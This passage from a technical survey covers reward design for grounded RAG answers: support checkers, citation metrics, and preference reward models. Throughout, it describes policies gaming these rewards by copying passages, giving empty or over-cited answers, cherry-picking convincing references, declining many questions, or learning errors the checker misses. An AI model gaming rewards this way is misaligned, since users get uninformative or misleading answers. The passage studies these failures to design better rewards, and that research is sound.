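Turning a support checker's output into a reward for a whole answer takes five steps: split the answer into pieces, pair each piece with passages, score each pair, apply a threshold, and average the results. Different choices at these steps can give the same answer very different rewards.

### Computing the reward

The faithfulness reward $R(y)$ from the introduction is the share of an answer's sentences $y_s$ whose probability of support, $g(y_s, P)$, reaches a threshold $\kappa$. Pham and colleagues set $\kappa$ at 0.5. The table below applies their rule to the five bridge answers, with invented probabilities. Its last column uses atomic claims, which each state one fact, instead of sentences.

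| Answer | Probability for each sentence | Reward by sentence | Reward by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 (3 of 3) |
| Own words | 0.94, 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.0 (2 of 2) |
| Partly unsupported | 0.97, 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.67 (2 of 3) |
| Empty | 0.98, 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 (2 of 2) |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0 | 0 or undefined |

A refusal such as "the passages are insufficient to answer the question" scores 0 if the checker treats it as an ordinary claim, because no passage supports it. If the scoring rule skips sentences that make no factual claim, there are no sentence scores left to average, and the programmer has to choose a score for the refusal. That choice largely determines whether the model gets more reward for refusing than for answering.

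The score also depends on how sentences are paired with documents. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) checks a sentence against one document $d_j$ at a time and keeps the highest score, $\max_j g(y_s, d_j)$. The sentence "Ines Falk designed the bridge, which opened in May 1931" would fail because the designer and the date appear in different passages. The partly unsupported answer's score would then drop from 0.5 to 0. Joining the passages into one text or splitting the sentence into two claims avoids the problem.

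Tang and colleagues found little benefit from splitting sentences into claims before checking them. They had a language model split each sentence into claims, usually two to four, and accepted the sentence only if every claim passed. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker rose by 0.3 points, while the accuracy of their own best checker fell by 1.4. Splitting also multiplies the number of checks. Biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic claims, and checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography. Sampling eight such answers to a question, as in GRPO, would bring the total to between 1,040 and 1,640 calls.

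This experiment tested verdicts on whole sentences, so it doesn't show whether sentences or claims make the better unit for a reward. Suppose the policy writes a sentence with four facts, one of them unsupported. A sentence-level reward gives it 0, the same as a sentence that is entirely wrong. A claim-level reward gives it 0.75, so removing the one bad fact and removing all four would affect training differently. However, errors by the model that splits sentences into claims can then change the reward.

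Some sentences also depend on earlier ones. For example, a checker may receive "It was then the longest bridge in the country" without the sentence that names the bridge. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite such sentences so that they stood alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims across seven datasets. The rewriting did not improve average accuracy for any checker they tried, perhaps because passages about a single subject make the reference easy to guess. It would be harder to guess if the retrieved passages described several bridges.

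### How researchers build checkers

The oldest approach uses a model built for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A support checker counts the last two outcomes as unsupported.

Honovich and colleagues released an entailment model of this kind with TRUE, their 2022 comparison of methods for measuring factual consistency. The model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 million examples. AlignScore, published by Zha and colleagues in 2023, is about thirty times smaller. Its 4.7 million training examples come from entailment and other language tasks, all recast as judging whether one text supports another.

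Tang and colleagues argued that the available data was too easy. A sentence in a generated answer often contains several facts, and different sentences in the document may support each one. Standard entailment datasets contain few such cases, so they used GPT-4 to construct them. One of their methods starts from a claim.

1. A language model splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "the bridge opened in May 1931" these might be "The bridge opened on the day the harbour lighthouse was first lit" and "The lighthouse was first lit in May 1931".
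3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences, which gives a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this gives an unsupported example.

The two documents are nearly identical and both about the right bridge, so a model can't tell them apart by topic or shared vocabulary. A companion method starts from real documents instead. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence. The program then deletes the section's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

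The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. The test was LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people marked whether documents support claims. Its measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
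|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE's entailment model | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5 on entailment data alone | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| AlignScore with synthetic data added | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | not public | none for this task | 75.3 | $107 |

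The two Flan-T5 rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same network, and the one trained on less data scores 13 points higher. At these 2024 prices, the 160,000 judgements in the introduction's training example would cost about $1,300 with GPT-4 and $3 with MiniCheck. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, set a new best score on LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, and Pham and colleagues use this model as their reward.

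### Small checkers and large judges in 2026

The alternative to a specialised checker is an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to decide whether the passages support the claim. On current figures, the judge is only slightly more accurate, if at all. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leaderboard as of mid-November, when the test had grown to eleven datasets and 29,320 claims. The best single model, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 79.5, and a 9-billion-parameter version averaged 77.8. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three models, reached 79.51. They also ran one of the three, a general-purpose frontier model, alone on about a tenth of the claims, where it scored 79.6 against 80.0 for the combination, a difference well within the noise.

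The scores behind these averages vary widely by dataset. The six leading models score between 87 and 91 on RAGTruth, which consists of answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied text. They score between 59 and 61 on ExpertQA, where specialists wrote the questions. A reward built on any of these models would be reasonably informative for ordinary questions but not much better than chance for specialist ones.

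Judges still differ widely in price. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a 2026 panel of ten small judges that scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy than a frontier judge, at roughly 1/64 of the price. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight off-the-shelf judges on 624 citations in a report containing deliberate errors. For each citation, a judge decided separately whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here for the citations a judge passes) at 0.750, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.724 at about 1/28 of the cost. The confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. The most expensive judge was not the best at both tasks, since GPT-5-mini led on relevance.

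In one example from their benchmark, a claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers the topic, but it does not support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum. Most disagreements about relevance among the judges who helped label the data arose from sources that were on topic but did not support the claim. Even large models fail to separate relevance from support unless the instructions distinguish the two.

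Training a small model on the task can also beat prompting a large one. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO in *HARPO* to train a 4-billion-parameter model that marks the unsupported parts of an answer. On RAGTruth, it detected answers containing unsupported text with an F1 of 78.1, against 69.6 for GPT-4o and 61.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of this lead comes from training on other RAGTruth examples, labelled by the same annotators. On the one task type that Yu and colleagues left out of training, the checker scored slightly below the model it started from.

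The two models also tended to make opposite errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, the large judge, caught 99% of the faulty answers, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were faulty, so using it as a reward would penalize many good answers. About 86% of the answers the small trained checker flagged were faulty, but it missed 28% of the faulty answers and would therefore reward many bad ones. Hobbs and Hinson's two cheaper models also tend to miss errors more than they raise false alarms, accepting about 89% of supported claims and catching about 67% of unsupported ones.

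### Entailment rewards for summaries

Researchers tried support checkers as rewards for summaries before they applied them to long answers with retrieved passages. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues rewarded a summariser when an entailment model judged that the source document implied the summary. Pham and colleagues cite this work for the trade-off between consistency and informativeness, in which the first rises and the second falls. The same trade-off recurs throughout the later research.

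Suppose each claim in a summary has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A one-claim summary passes an all-or-nothing check 90% of the time, and a five-claim summary passes 59% of the time, so the policy gains by including less. Averaging over sentences or claims removes this penalty, since both summaries then have an expected score of 0.9. But claims differ in risk, so the policy can still raise its expected average by dropping the riskiest one, and neither scoring method gives credit for including more information.

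### Citation recall and precision

When an answer must cite its passages, a checker can score the citations as well as the text. The usual measures come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen, Yu and Chen published in 2023. If $C_s$ is the set of passages that sentence $s$ cites, citation recall is the share of sentences that their own citations support:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[g(y_s, C_s) \ge \kappa\right]$$

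The formula is the same as the faithfulness reward, except that the checker uses only the cited passages instead of everything retrieved. A sentence with no citation counts as a failure.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation counts if the cited passages together support the sentence and its own passage either supports the sentence alone or is one the others can't support it without. The second option covers sentences that combine sources. For example, "Ines Falk designed the bridge, which opened in May 1931" may cite one passage for the designer and another for the date. Neither passage supports the whole sentence alone, but both citations count because removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported.

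Suppose the own-words answer cites the designer and traffic passages for its first sentence and the date passage for its second. Recall is 1.0 because each sentence's citations fully support it. Precision is 2/3 because the traffic passage adds no support.

Recall and precision each partly make up for a weakness in the other. A policy rewarded only for recall could cite every passage after every sentence, while one rewarded only for precision could cite a source for a single safe sentence and leave the rest uncited, since precision only scores citations that are present. Precision can also penalize a passage too heavily when it supports half of a sentence and another passage supports all of it. Neither measure takes the question as input, so the empty bridge answer, which cites the designer passage and the date passage, scores 1.0 on both.

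An answer therefore needs a separate reward for its content. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate rewards for the correctness of the answer and the quality of its citations. A correctness reward would give the empty answer nothing, but it requires reference answers, which a checker working from passages alone does not need.

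### RAG-Zeval: learning to score from rankings

Training a better evaluator usually requires people to label many claims. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training on rankings of whole answers. Its evaluator reads a question, the passages and several answers. It lists the atomic claims in each answer, quotes evidence for the supported ones, and scores the answer by the share of its claims that the passages support. Training uses only the order of the answers, so no one has to supply the correct scores.

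That order comes from how Li and colleagues generated the answers. At each token, a language model computes its scores (logits) twice, once with the passage $c$ in its prompt and once without, and a weight $\alpha$ mixes the two:

$$y_i \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(\cdot \mid q, c, y_{<i}) - \alpha\,\ell(\cdot \mid q, y_{<i})\big]$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the model writes normally from the passage. At $-0.5$ it gives equal weight to the passage and its memory, at $-1$ it ignores the passage, and a value of $-1.4$ pushes it away from what the passage suggests. Li and colleagues assume that answers with higher $\alpha$ are better supported. The assumption must fail sometimes, because an answer written from memory can happen to agree with the passage.

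GRPO then trains the evaluator, which earns a reward of 1 if its scores put all the answers in the assumed order, plus up to 0.5 for quoting evidence word for word. A wrong order earns 0 and malformed output earns −0.5. Ties count as wrong, which encourages the evaluator to make fine distinctions, and early in training it did learn to split answers into more claims.

On a test of 50 questions, each with one answer written from a Wikipedia page and one written without it, the trained 7-billion-parameter evaluator preferred the more faithful answer 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored 97.0% with the same instructions, a difference of about one question. The test is easy, since ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, reached 90%. On a harder test with 280 pairs of answers, training raised the correlation between the evaluator's correctness scores and human preferences from 0.427 to 0.501, below GPT-4o's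 0.585.

In the ablations, rewarding the evaluator only for finding the best answer gave a correlation of 0.406, lower than with no training. Training a model to output the ranking without listing claims gave 0.359. Full rankings and explicit claims both seem to be needed, at least at this size. Li and colleagues tested RAG-Zeval as a judge of finished answers, so it is unclear how well it would work as a reward for training a policy. In principle it suits GRPO, which also relies on comparing answers to the same question.

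### Faithfulness judges in released models

At least one developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has used a support checker to train a released model. Its *Kimi K2* technical report (2025) describes a judge model that checks each sentence for factual claims without supporting evidence in the context. Moonshot trained the judge and used it as a reward model during reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for mathematics, coding and other tasks.

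Kimi K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which measures whether long answers stay within a supplied document, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 86.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 83.6. The report gives no comparison with a version trained without the judge, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed. Moonshot also modelled its judge on the evaluation method of FACTS Grounding, so the score is weaker evidence of a general improvement than a score on an unrelated test would be.

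Models still need such training. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on Vectara's leaderboard for document summaries.

### Binary or graded scores

With a threshold, the own-words sentence at 0.72 earns as much as a copied one at 0.99. Once every sentence in a group passes, GRPO also has no signal to learn from. Pham and colleagues therefore tried a graded credit for a sentence with probability $p$:

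$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\right\}$$

The credit rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at certainty. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a probability of 0.72 earns 0.53 and 0.99 earns 0.99. Averaged over sentences, the own-words answer would get 0.72, the empty answer 0.96 and the copied answer 0.99. Grading restores a learning signal, but on its own it would favour copied and empty sentences, because checkers give those the highest probabilities. Pham and colleagues use graded credit only together with tests that withhold credit from both kinds of sentence. With those tests in place, replacing graded credit with binary credit raised the error rate on all five of their question sets, from 2.9% to 3.5% on average for one 9-billion-parameter model. The error rate is the share of sentences the model wrote itself that a held-out judge found unsupported.

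A reward can also be graded without using the checker's confidence. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), which applies an LLM judge to reasoning as well as answers, averages several yes-or-no checks during training and uses a single overall verdict for evaluation. Yu and colleagues grade by length. An answer earns 1 if their checker marks nothing, and otherwise loses the fraction of its text that the checker marked:

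$$R_{\text{hallu}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if nothing is marked} \\ -|\hat S|/|y| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the checker marks the whole sentence about the longest bridge, the partly unsupported answer gets −0.45. Under this rule, the first marked word in a long answer lowers the reward by slightly more than one point, and each further word lowers it very little. After a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on this reward and another for writing quality, its rate of flawed answers on a set of multi-document questions fell from 3.29% to 1.02%. The same checker supplied the reward and counted the flawed answers, so some of the drop may reflect the policy learning to make errors that the checker misses.

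### One reward per answer or one per sentence

Standard GRPO gives each answer a single advantage, so it also lowers the probability of the supported sentences in a low-scoring answer, as the introduction showed. The alternative is to standardise the scores of all sentences in the group and give each sentence its own advantage. In a group made up of the copied, own-words, partly unsupported and empty bridge answers, seven of the eight sentences pass the binary threshold.

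| Sentences | Advantage, one reward per answer | Advantage, one per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All six in the copied, own-words and empty answers | +0.58 | +0.38 |
| "Ines Falk designed the bridge, which opened in May 1931." | −1.73 | +0.38 |
| "It was then the longest bridge in the country." | −1.73 | −2.65 |

With one reward per sentence, the blame falls where the error is.

Pham and colleagues compared sentence-level and answer-level rewards on four models, using the same checker and KL penalty. Sentence-level rewards gave the lower error rate on three of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate fell from 17.9% before training to 10.7% with sentence-level rewards and 12.5% with answer-level rewards. On the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, the answer-level reward gave the lower rate, 3.1% against 4.5%, but the model trained with it declined to answer 44% of the questions. Each trained model's figure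 comes from a single training run. Scoring sentences separately did not discourage copying, because a copied sentence passes the checker just as easily when scored alone.

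## Reward models trained on preferences between answers

A support checker doesn't take the question as input, so the empty answer "The Ostrey Bridge has a designer" scores 1.0. A preference reward model takes the question, some or all of the evidence and a whole answer, and returns one number for overall quality. It can therefore learn to give that answer a low score. But it is trained on pairs of answers without a definition of quality, so its score ends up measuring whatever separated the preferred answers from the rest.

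### Learning from one pair

Each training example has a prompt $x$ (the question plus the passages), a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a way to turn scores into the probability that one item beats another, and reward models still use it. The probability that $y_c$ wins is the sigmoid of the difference in scores, and training minimises its negative logarithm:

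$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The DPO loss has the same form, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of a separate network's score.

Suppose an annotator prefers the own-words answer about the bridge to the partly unsupported one, but an untrained reward model scores the preferred answer 0.9 and the other 1.4. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the scores reach 1.6 and 0.6, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The size of the gradient on each score, which equals one minus the probability, has fallen from 0.62 to 0.27.

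The label doesn't include a reason. The annotator may have objected to the invented claim about the longest bridge, the answer's length or its phrasing, and the update would be the same in each case. The model can learn which difference mattered only from the other pairs in the data. If unsupported answers are also usually longer, a model that penalises length will fit the labels well.

Like the pairwise margin loss for rerankers, this loss does not fix the absolute level of the scores, so answers to two different questions can have equal scores but differ in quality.

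### Choosing among answers with quoted evidence

OpenAI and DeepMind built the first large systems of this kind. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, save quotations and write an answer that cites them. They had the models cite quotations partly so that annotators could check a claim against its source instead of researching it themselves. They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win for each answer.

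Choosing the best of 64 answers with the reward model worked better than training against it with PPO. People preferred the chosen answer to a single sample from the same model 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO-trained model's answer 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have over-optimised the reward model more easily, since few of the answers used to train the reward model came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

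*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which pairs every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Raters marked whether each of two answers was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose between them. A reward model with 7 billion parameters learned from 33,242 of these comparisons. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

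| Questions | Policy | First answer | Best of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Imitation only | 50.4% | 80.0% (n = 64) |
| Natural Questions | Reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | Imitation only | 36.4% | 57.9% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Each set has only 115 to 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. This makes the order within the last column uncertain, but it does not put the gain from choosing among answers in doubt.

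GopherCite used the same reward model to determine when to decline a question. It returned "I don't know" whenever the best score fell below a fixed threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5. The pairwise loss alone does not ensure that scores are comparable across questions, but Menick and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict whether each individual answer was plausible and supported, which may be why the threshold worked.

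Menick and colleagues' reward model saw only the quotation, as a user would, and not the page around it. If a web page listed "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1913" among the errors of an old guidebook, the policy could quote that sentence and score well. Menick and colleagues found misleading quotations, and their system became no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT improved on GPT-3 on these questions, perhaps because its annotators had instructions to favour trustworthy sources. Even so, Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure for WebGPT rewards a model for cherry-picking references that annotators will find convincing.

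### Three rewards that pull apart

Scoring different qualities of an answer separately reveals trade-offs that an overall preference hides. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark individual errors in answers written from supplied passages, and trained three reward models. The first is trained to detect irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of the answer, and the second to detect sentences with false or unverifiable facts. The third scores the completeness of the whole answer and is the only one trained on pairwise comparisons of answers.

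They then trained a policy with PPO on all three reward models, and again with each one left out in turn. The first two columns show the share of text that the reward models pass, and the third shows an average score.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
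| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages without the relevance reward, and when the factuality reward was removed instead, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made up a good deal. Small changes in the weights had similar effects. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the relevance score from 0.425 to 0.637, but factuality fell from 0.860 to 0.760 and completeness from 0.241 to −0.231. Wu and colleagues think that the relevance model discourages the policy from using background in the passages, and that answers written without that background contain more errors. All these scores come from the reward models used in training, but the same pattern appeared in 24 of 30 examples checked by hand.

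For comparison, they trained an ordinary preference model on the same annotators' overall choices. It predicted 57.2% of held-out choices correctly, against 70.9% for the completeness model, whose pairs differed on one defined quality. A policy trained on the overall model still made far fewer factual errors than the starting policy, by human count, though it produced more irrelevant text. A reward model that is only slightly better than chance on individual pairs can therefore still improve a policy in some respects. When annotators compared overall quality, separate rewards had a modest advantage: they preferred the policy with three rewards in 30.5% of cases and the one with a single reward in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

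### How general reward models score on retrieved evidence

Most published reward models were trained on general conversations, with short prompts and no retrieved passages. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, measured how well such models judge RAG answers. They took questions from 18 datasets, fetched passages with six retrievers and had 24 language models write answers. Four commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated each answer on five-point scales. Jin and colleagues dropped prompts on which the four disagreed, averaged the ratings and kept pairs whose averages differed by one to two points. That left 1,485 pairs. On a sample of 300, the labels correlated at 0.84 with a human annotator's.

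They tested 45 models. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Helpful | Multi-step reasoning | Citations | Harmless | Declining | Conflicting passages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 85.9 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 91.6 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 80.5 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (v0.2) | 80.9 | 74.5 | 67.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
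| GPT-4o with a prompt | 75.2 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B (implicit) | 66.8 | 56.2 | 63.7 | 29.7 | 53.9 | 42.4 | 55.1 |

Several of these models exceed 90% on general benchmarks. The models were least accurate on citations, averaging about ten points below the helpfulness category. Judging the citation pairs correctly requires detecting a missing or superfluous reference on a single sentence, which rarely matters in ordinary chat.

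The last row shows an implicit reward model, a policy trained with DPO that scores an answer by the probability it assigns to it. Models of this type did worst, likely in part because the sum of log-probabilities gets lower as an answer gets longer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) notes that this can systematically favour the shorter of two answers when their lengths differ a lot.

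Jin and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well a reward model selects correct answers. Seven reward models each chose the best of 32 answers to multi-step questions, and the improvement in correctness had an average correlation of 0.80 with the models' accuracy on the reasoning category. This is encouraging for best-of-n, though seven models is a small sample and correct answers are not necessarily faithful. Benchmark accuracy is less closely linked to training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark, finds that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results from reinforcement learning, and advises reusing a top model's training recipe instead of the finished model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests one reason is that the reward model scores only the current policy's answers during training, and these may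 differ greatly from the benchmark's.

Another benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench (Xu et al., 2025), contains 2,000 pairs of responses, including some where the passages can't answer the question and the better response says so. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc et al.) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model picked the better response in only 8% of these pairs, when guessing at random would get 50%. The model had evidently learned to prefer answers to refusals, which is usually right in general conversation but wrong for these pairs. A policy trained on its scores would learn to answer even when the passages don't contain the answer.

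### RAGferee: pairs made from question-answering data

Coman and colleagues wanted training pairs in which grounding rather than style determines which answer is preferred. They started from MS MARCO, where each question comes with ten passages and labels showing which ones contributed to the reference answer. When they could not trace a contributing passage to its full document, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. These questions are harder than ones with no relevant passages because the remaining passages are on topic but lack the evidence needed to answer.

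Seven families of openly licensed models then wrote answers, and one model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled each answer separately. It recorded whether the answer addressed the question, whether the passages backed its facts and whether it properly declined. Simple rules turned the labels into pairs:

- For an answerable question, the chosen answer addresses the question and is factual by the passages. The rejected one misses the question, or addresses it with facts the passages don't back.
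- For an unanswerable question, the chosen answer declines and the rejected one attempts an answer.

Coman and colleagues also balanced how often each model's answers appeared as chosen and rejected, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising a writing style. They trained on 4,000 pairs, nine-tenths of them answerable. The four resulting reward models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, scored between 70.0 and 75.2 on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7 for the best general model of the same design.

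| Type of pair | Skywork-Reward 27B (80,000 general pairs) | RAGferee 24B (4,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, one response refuses | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Unanswerable, one response refuses | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5 | 76.5 |
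| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6 | 57.0 |

The rows for unanswerable questions and concise answers to questions account for almost three-quarters of the improvement. The faithfulness gains of 10 and 14 points contribute only a fifth. Much of what the reward model learned from the 4,000 pairs was therefore when a response should decline to answer and when it should end.

The passages were essential. Models trained on pairs without them scored between 52.3 and 56.9, about the same as general reward models.

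On RAG-RewardBench the order reverses, with the RAGferee models scoring 59.2 to 63.1 and four general models scoring 67.3 to 74.1. Coman and colleagues reply that this benchmark hardly tests grounding. When they deleted the passages, the general models lost only three to five points, and their own models improved. The general models' results show that a reward model can reach 70% on RAG-RewardBench without any evidence, so a high score there is a poor measure of grounding. The improvement in their own models is more awkward for them, because a grounded judge needs the passages and should not do worse with them. Their models may have adapted to the kind of passages in MS MARCO. I would not choose a reward model based on either benchmark alone.

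They did not train a policy on RAGferee, and list its use for that purpose as an open question.

### RAG-Reward: from labels to a trained policy

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, took the further step. Their 35,000 training pairs cover answers to web questions, descriptions of restaurants written from structured data, and summaries of news articles. For each prompt, two of twelve language models wrote a response, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared them on four criteria:

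- hallucination, meaning content that the supplied material doesn't back
- comprehensiveness
- verbosity
- attribution, for the web questions only, which asks whether the response refers to its sources

o3-mini was prompted to weigh the first two criteria more heavily and then give one overall preference. The preferred answer can therefore still be flawed, for instance faithful but wordy.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best existing reward model tested. Part of the gap arises because the test labels came from the same judge as the new model's training labels. Human annotators following the same criteria agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 pairs. If the human choices are taken as correct, about one label in five is wrong, and the reward model's accuracy against people is unknown. The paper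 also reports that o3-mini upheld 97.3% of its verdicts when reviewing them, but it was shown the first verdict, so this is weak evidence of reliability.

Zhang and colleagues used rejection sampling for the policy, with 16 responses to each prompt. They then compared new responses with the original model's.

| Judge of the comparison | Mistral 7B: new response preferred | Llama 3.2 3B: new response preferred |
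|---|---|---|
| The reward model | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| o3-mini | 68.4% | 65.6% |
| People (150 responses) | 66.0% | not tested |

The human figure is the most trustworthy of the three, because the reward model selected the training responses and was itself trained using o3-mini. It is close to the other two, so one round of this training didn't improve the results judged by models much more than those judged by people. But all three figures measure overall preference, so they can't show how much of the gain came from fewer unsupported claims and how much from better coverage or tidier prose.

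### What an LLM's labels pass on

RAGferee and RAG-Reward each rely on a single labelling model. If that model favours a feature for reasons unrelated to quality, the reward model can learn the same preference, and the policy can learn to produce that feature. Citations could be one such feature. Suppose one answer says that the Ostrey Bridge was then the longest in the country and cites the traffic passage, which doesn't support the claim, while another answer leaves the claim out. A labeller that credits citations without checking them would reward the first answer for its false citation.

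There is reasonable evidence that signs of authority affect language models. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented source labels to answers and swapped them. On ELI5 questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 7 points towards answers labelled as human over those labelled as of unknown origin, and the label "Expert" had the strongest effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on claims with and without citations. Adding a real or fabricated citation raised hallucination rates. The increase was 3 to 22 points when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. However, these seven models were responding to single claims rather than labelling pairs.

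By contrast, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added real, reputable references to the end of finished answers, and GPT-4o-mini's scores did not rise. The judge often called the references unnecessary and marked the answer down. A list at the end is easier to dismiss than a citation attached to a particular sentence, so the result is only partly reassuring.

Two papers offer sharper tests of whether fake citations sway a judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses a prompt that invents a plausible book with an author and page number. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a model add fake studies to wrong answers and rewrite the right ones in a casual, hedging tone. The second test is hard, but a judge that fails it might be reacting to the tone rather than the citations. A more direct test of a trained reward model would follow the first design, adding an invented reference to the worse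 answer in each pair, changing nothing else, and counting how often the order flips.

Coman and colleagues acknowledge that using one labeller may introduce bias and that they never compared the labels with human judgements. They propose using a panel of labellers. Their design offers some protection, because DeepSeek-V3 answered narrow questions about one answer at a time instead of choosing between two. RAG-Reward is more exposed to bias, because its attribution criterion explicitly calls for references. Zhang and colleagues' defence is the 81% agreement with people, which would not reveal a bias that people share. A panel like the one used for RAG-RewardBench has a similar limit, because averaging removes the biases of a single judge but not those common to all four.

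### Replacing the preference with specific verdicts

A more recent approach replaces the overall preference with a judgment of what the citations establish. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed a check for correctness. A third cited several pages that traced back to too few independent origins, as when three sites repeat one press release. Such an answer looks especially well supported to a labeller who favours references.

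The reward model applies up to six checks in order, including whether a central claim has a citation, whether its sources are independent, and whether the answer identifies and resolves conflicts between them. The first failed check sets a label from 1 to 6, and an answer that passes every check gets 7. A 4-billion-parameter version gave the right label on 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. Much larger recent models, given only a prompt, ranged from 21.9% for Gemma 4 31B to 86.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash, so specialised training is still useful despite general progress.

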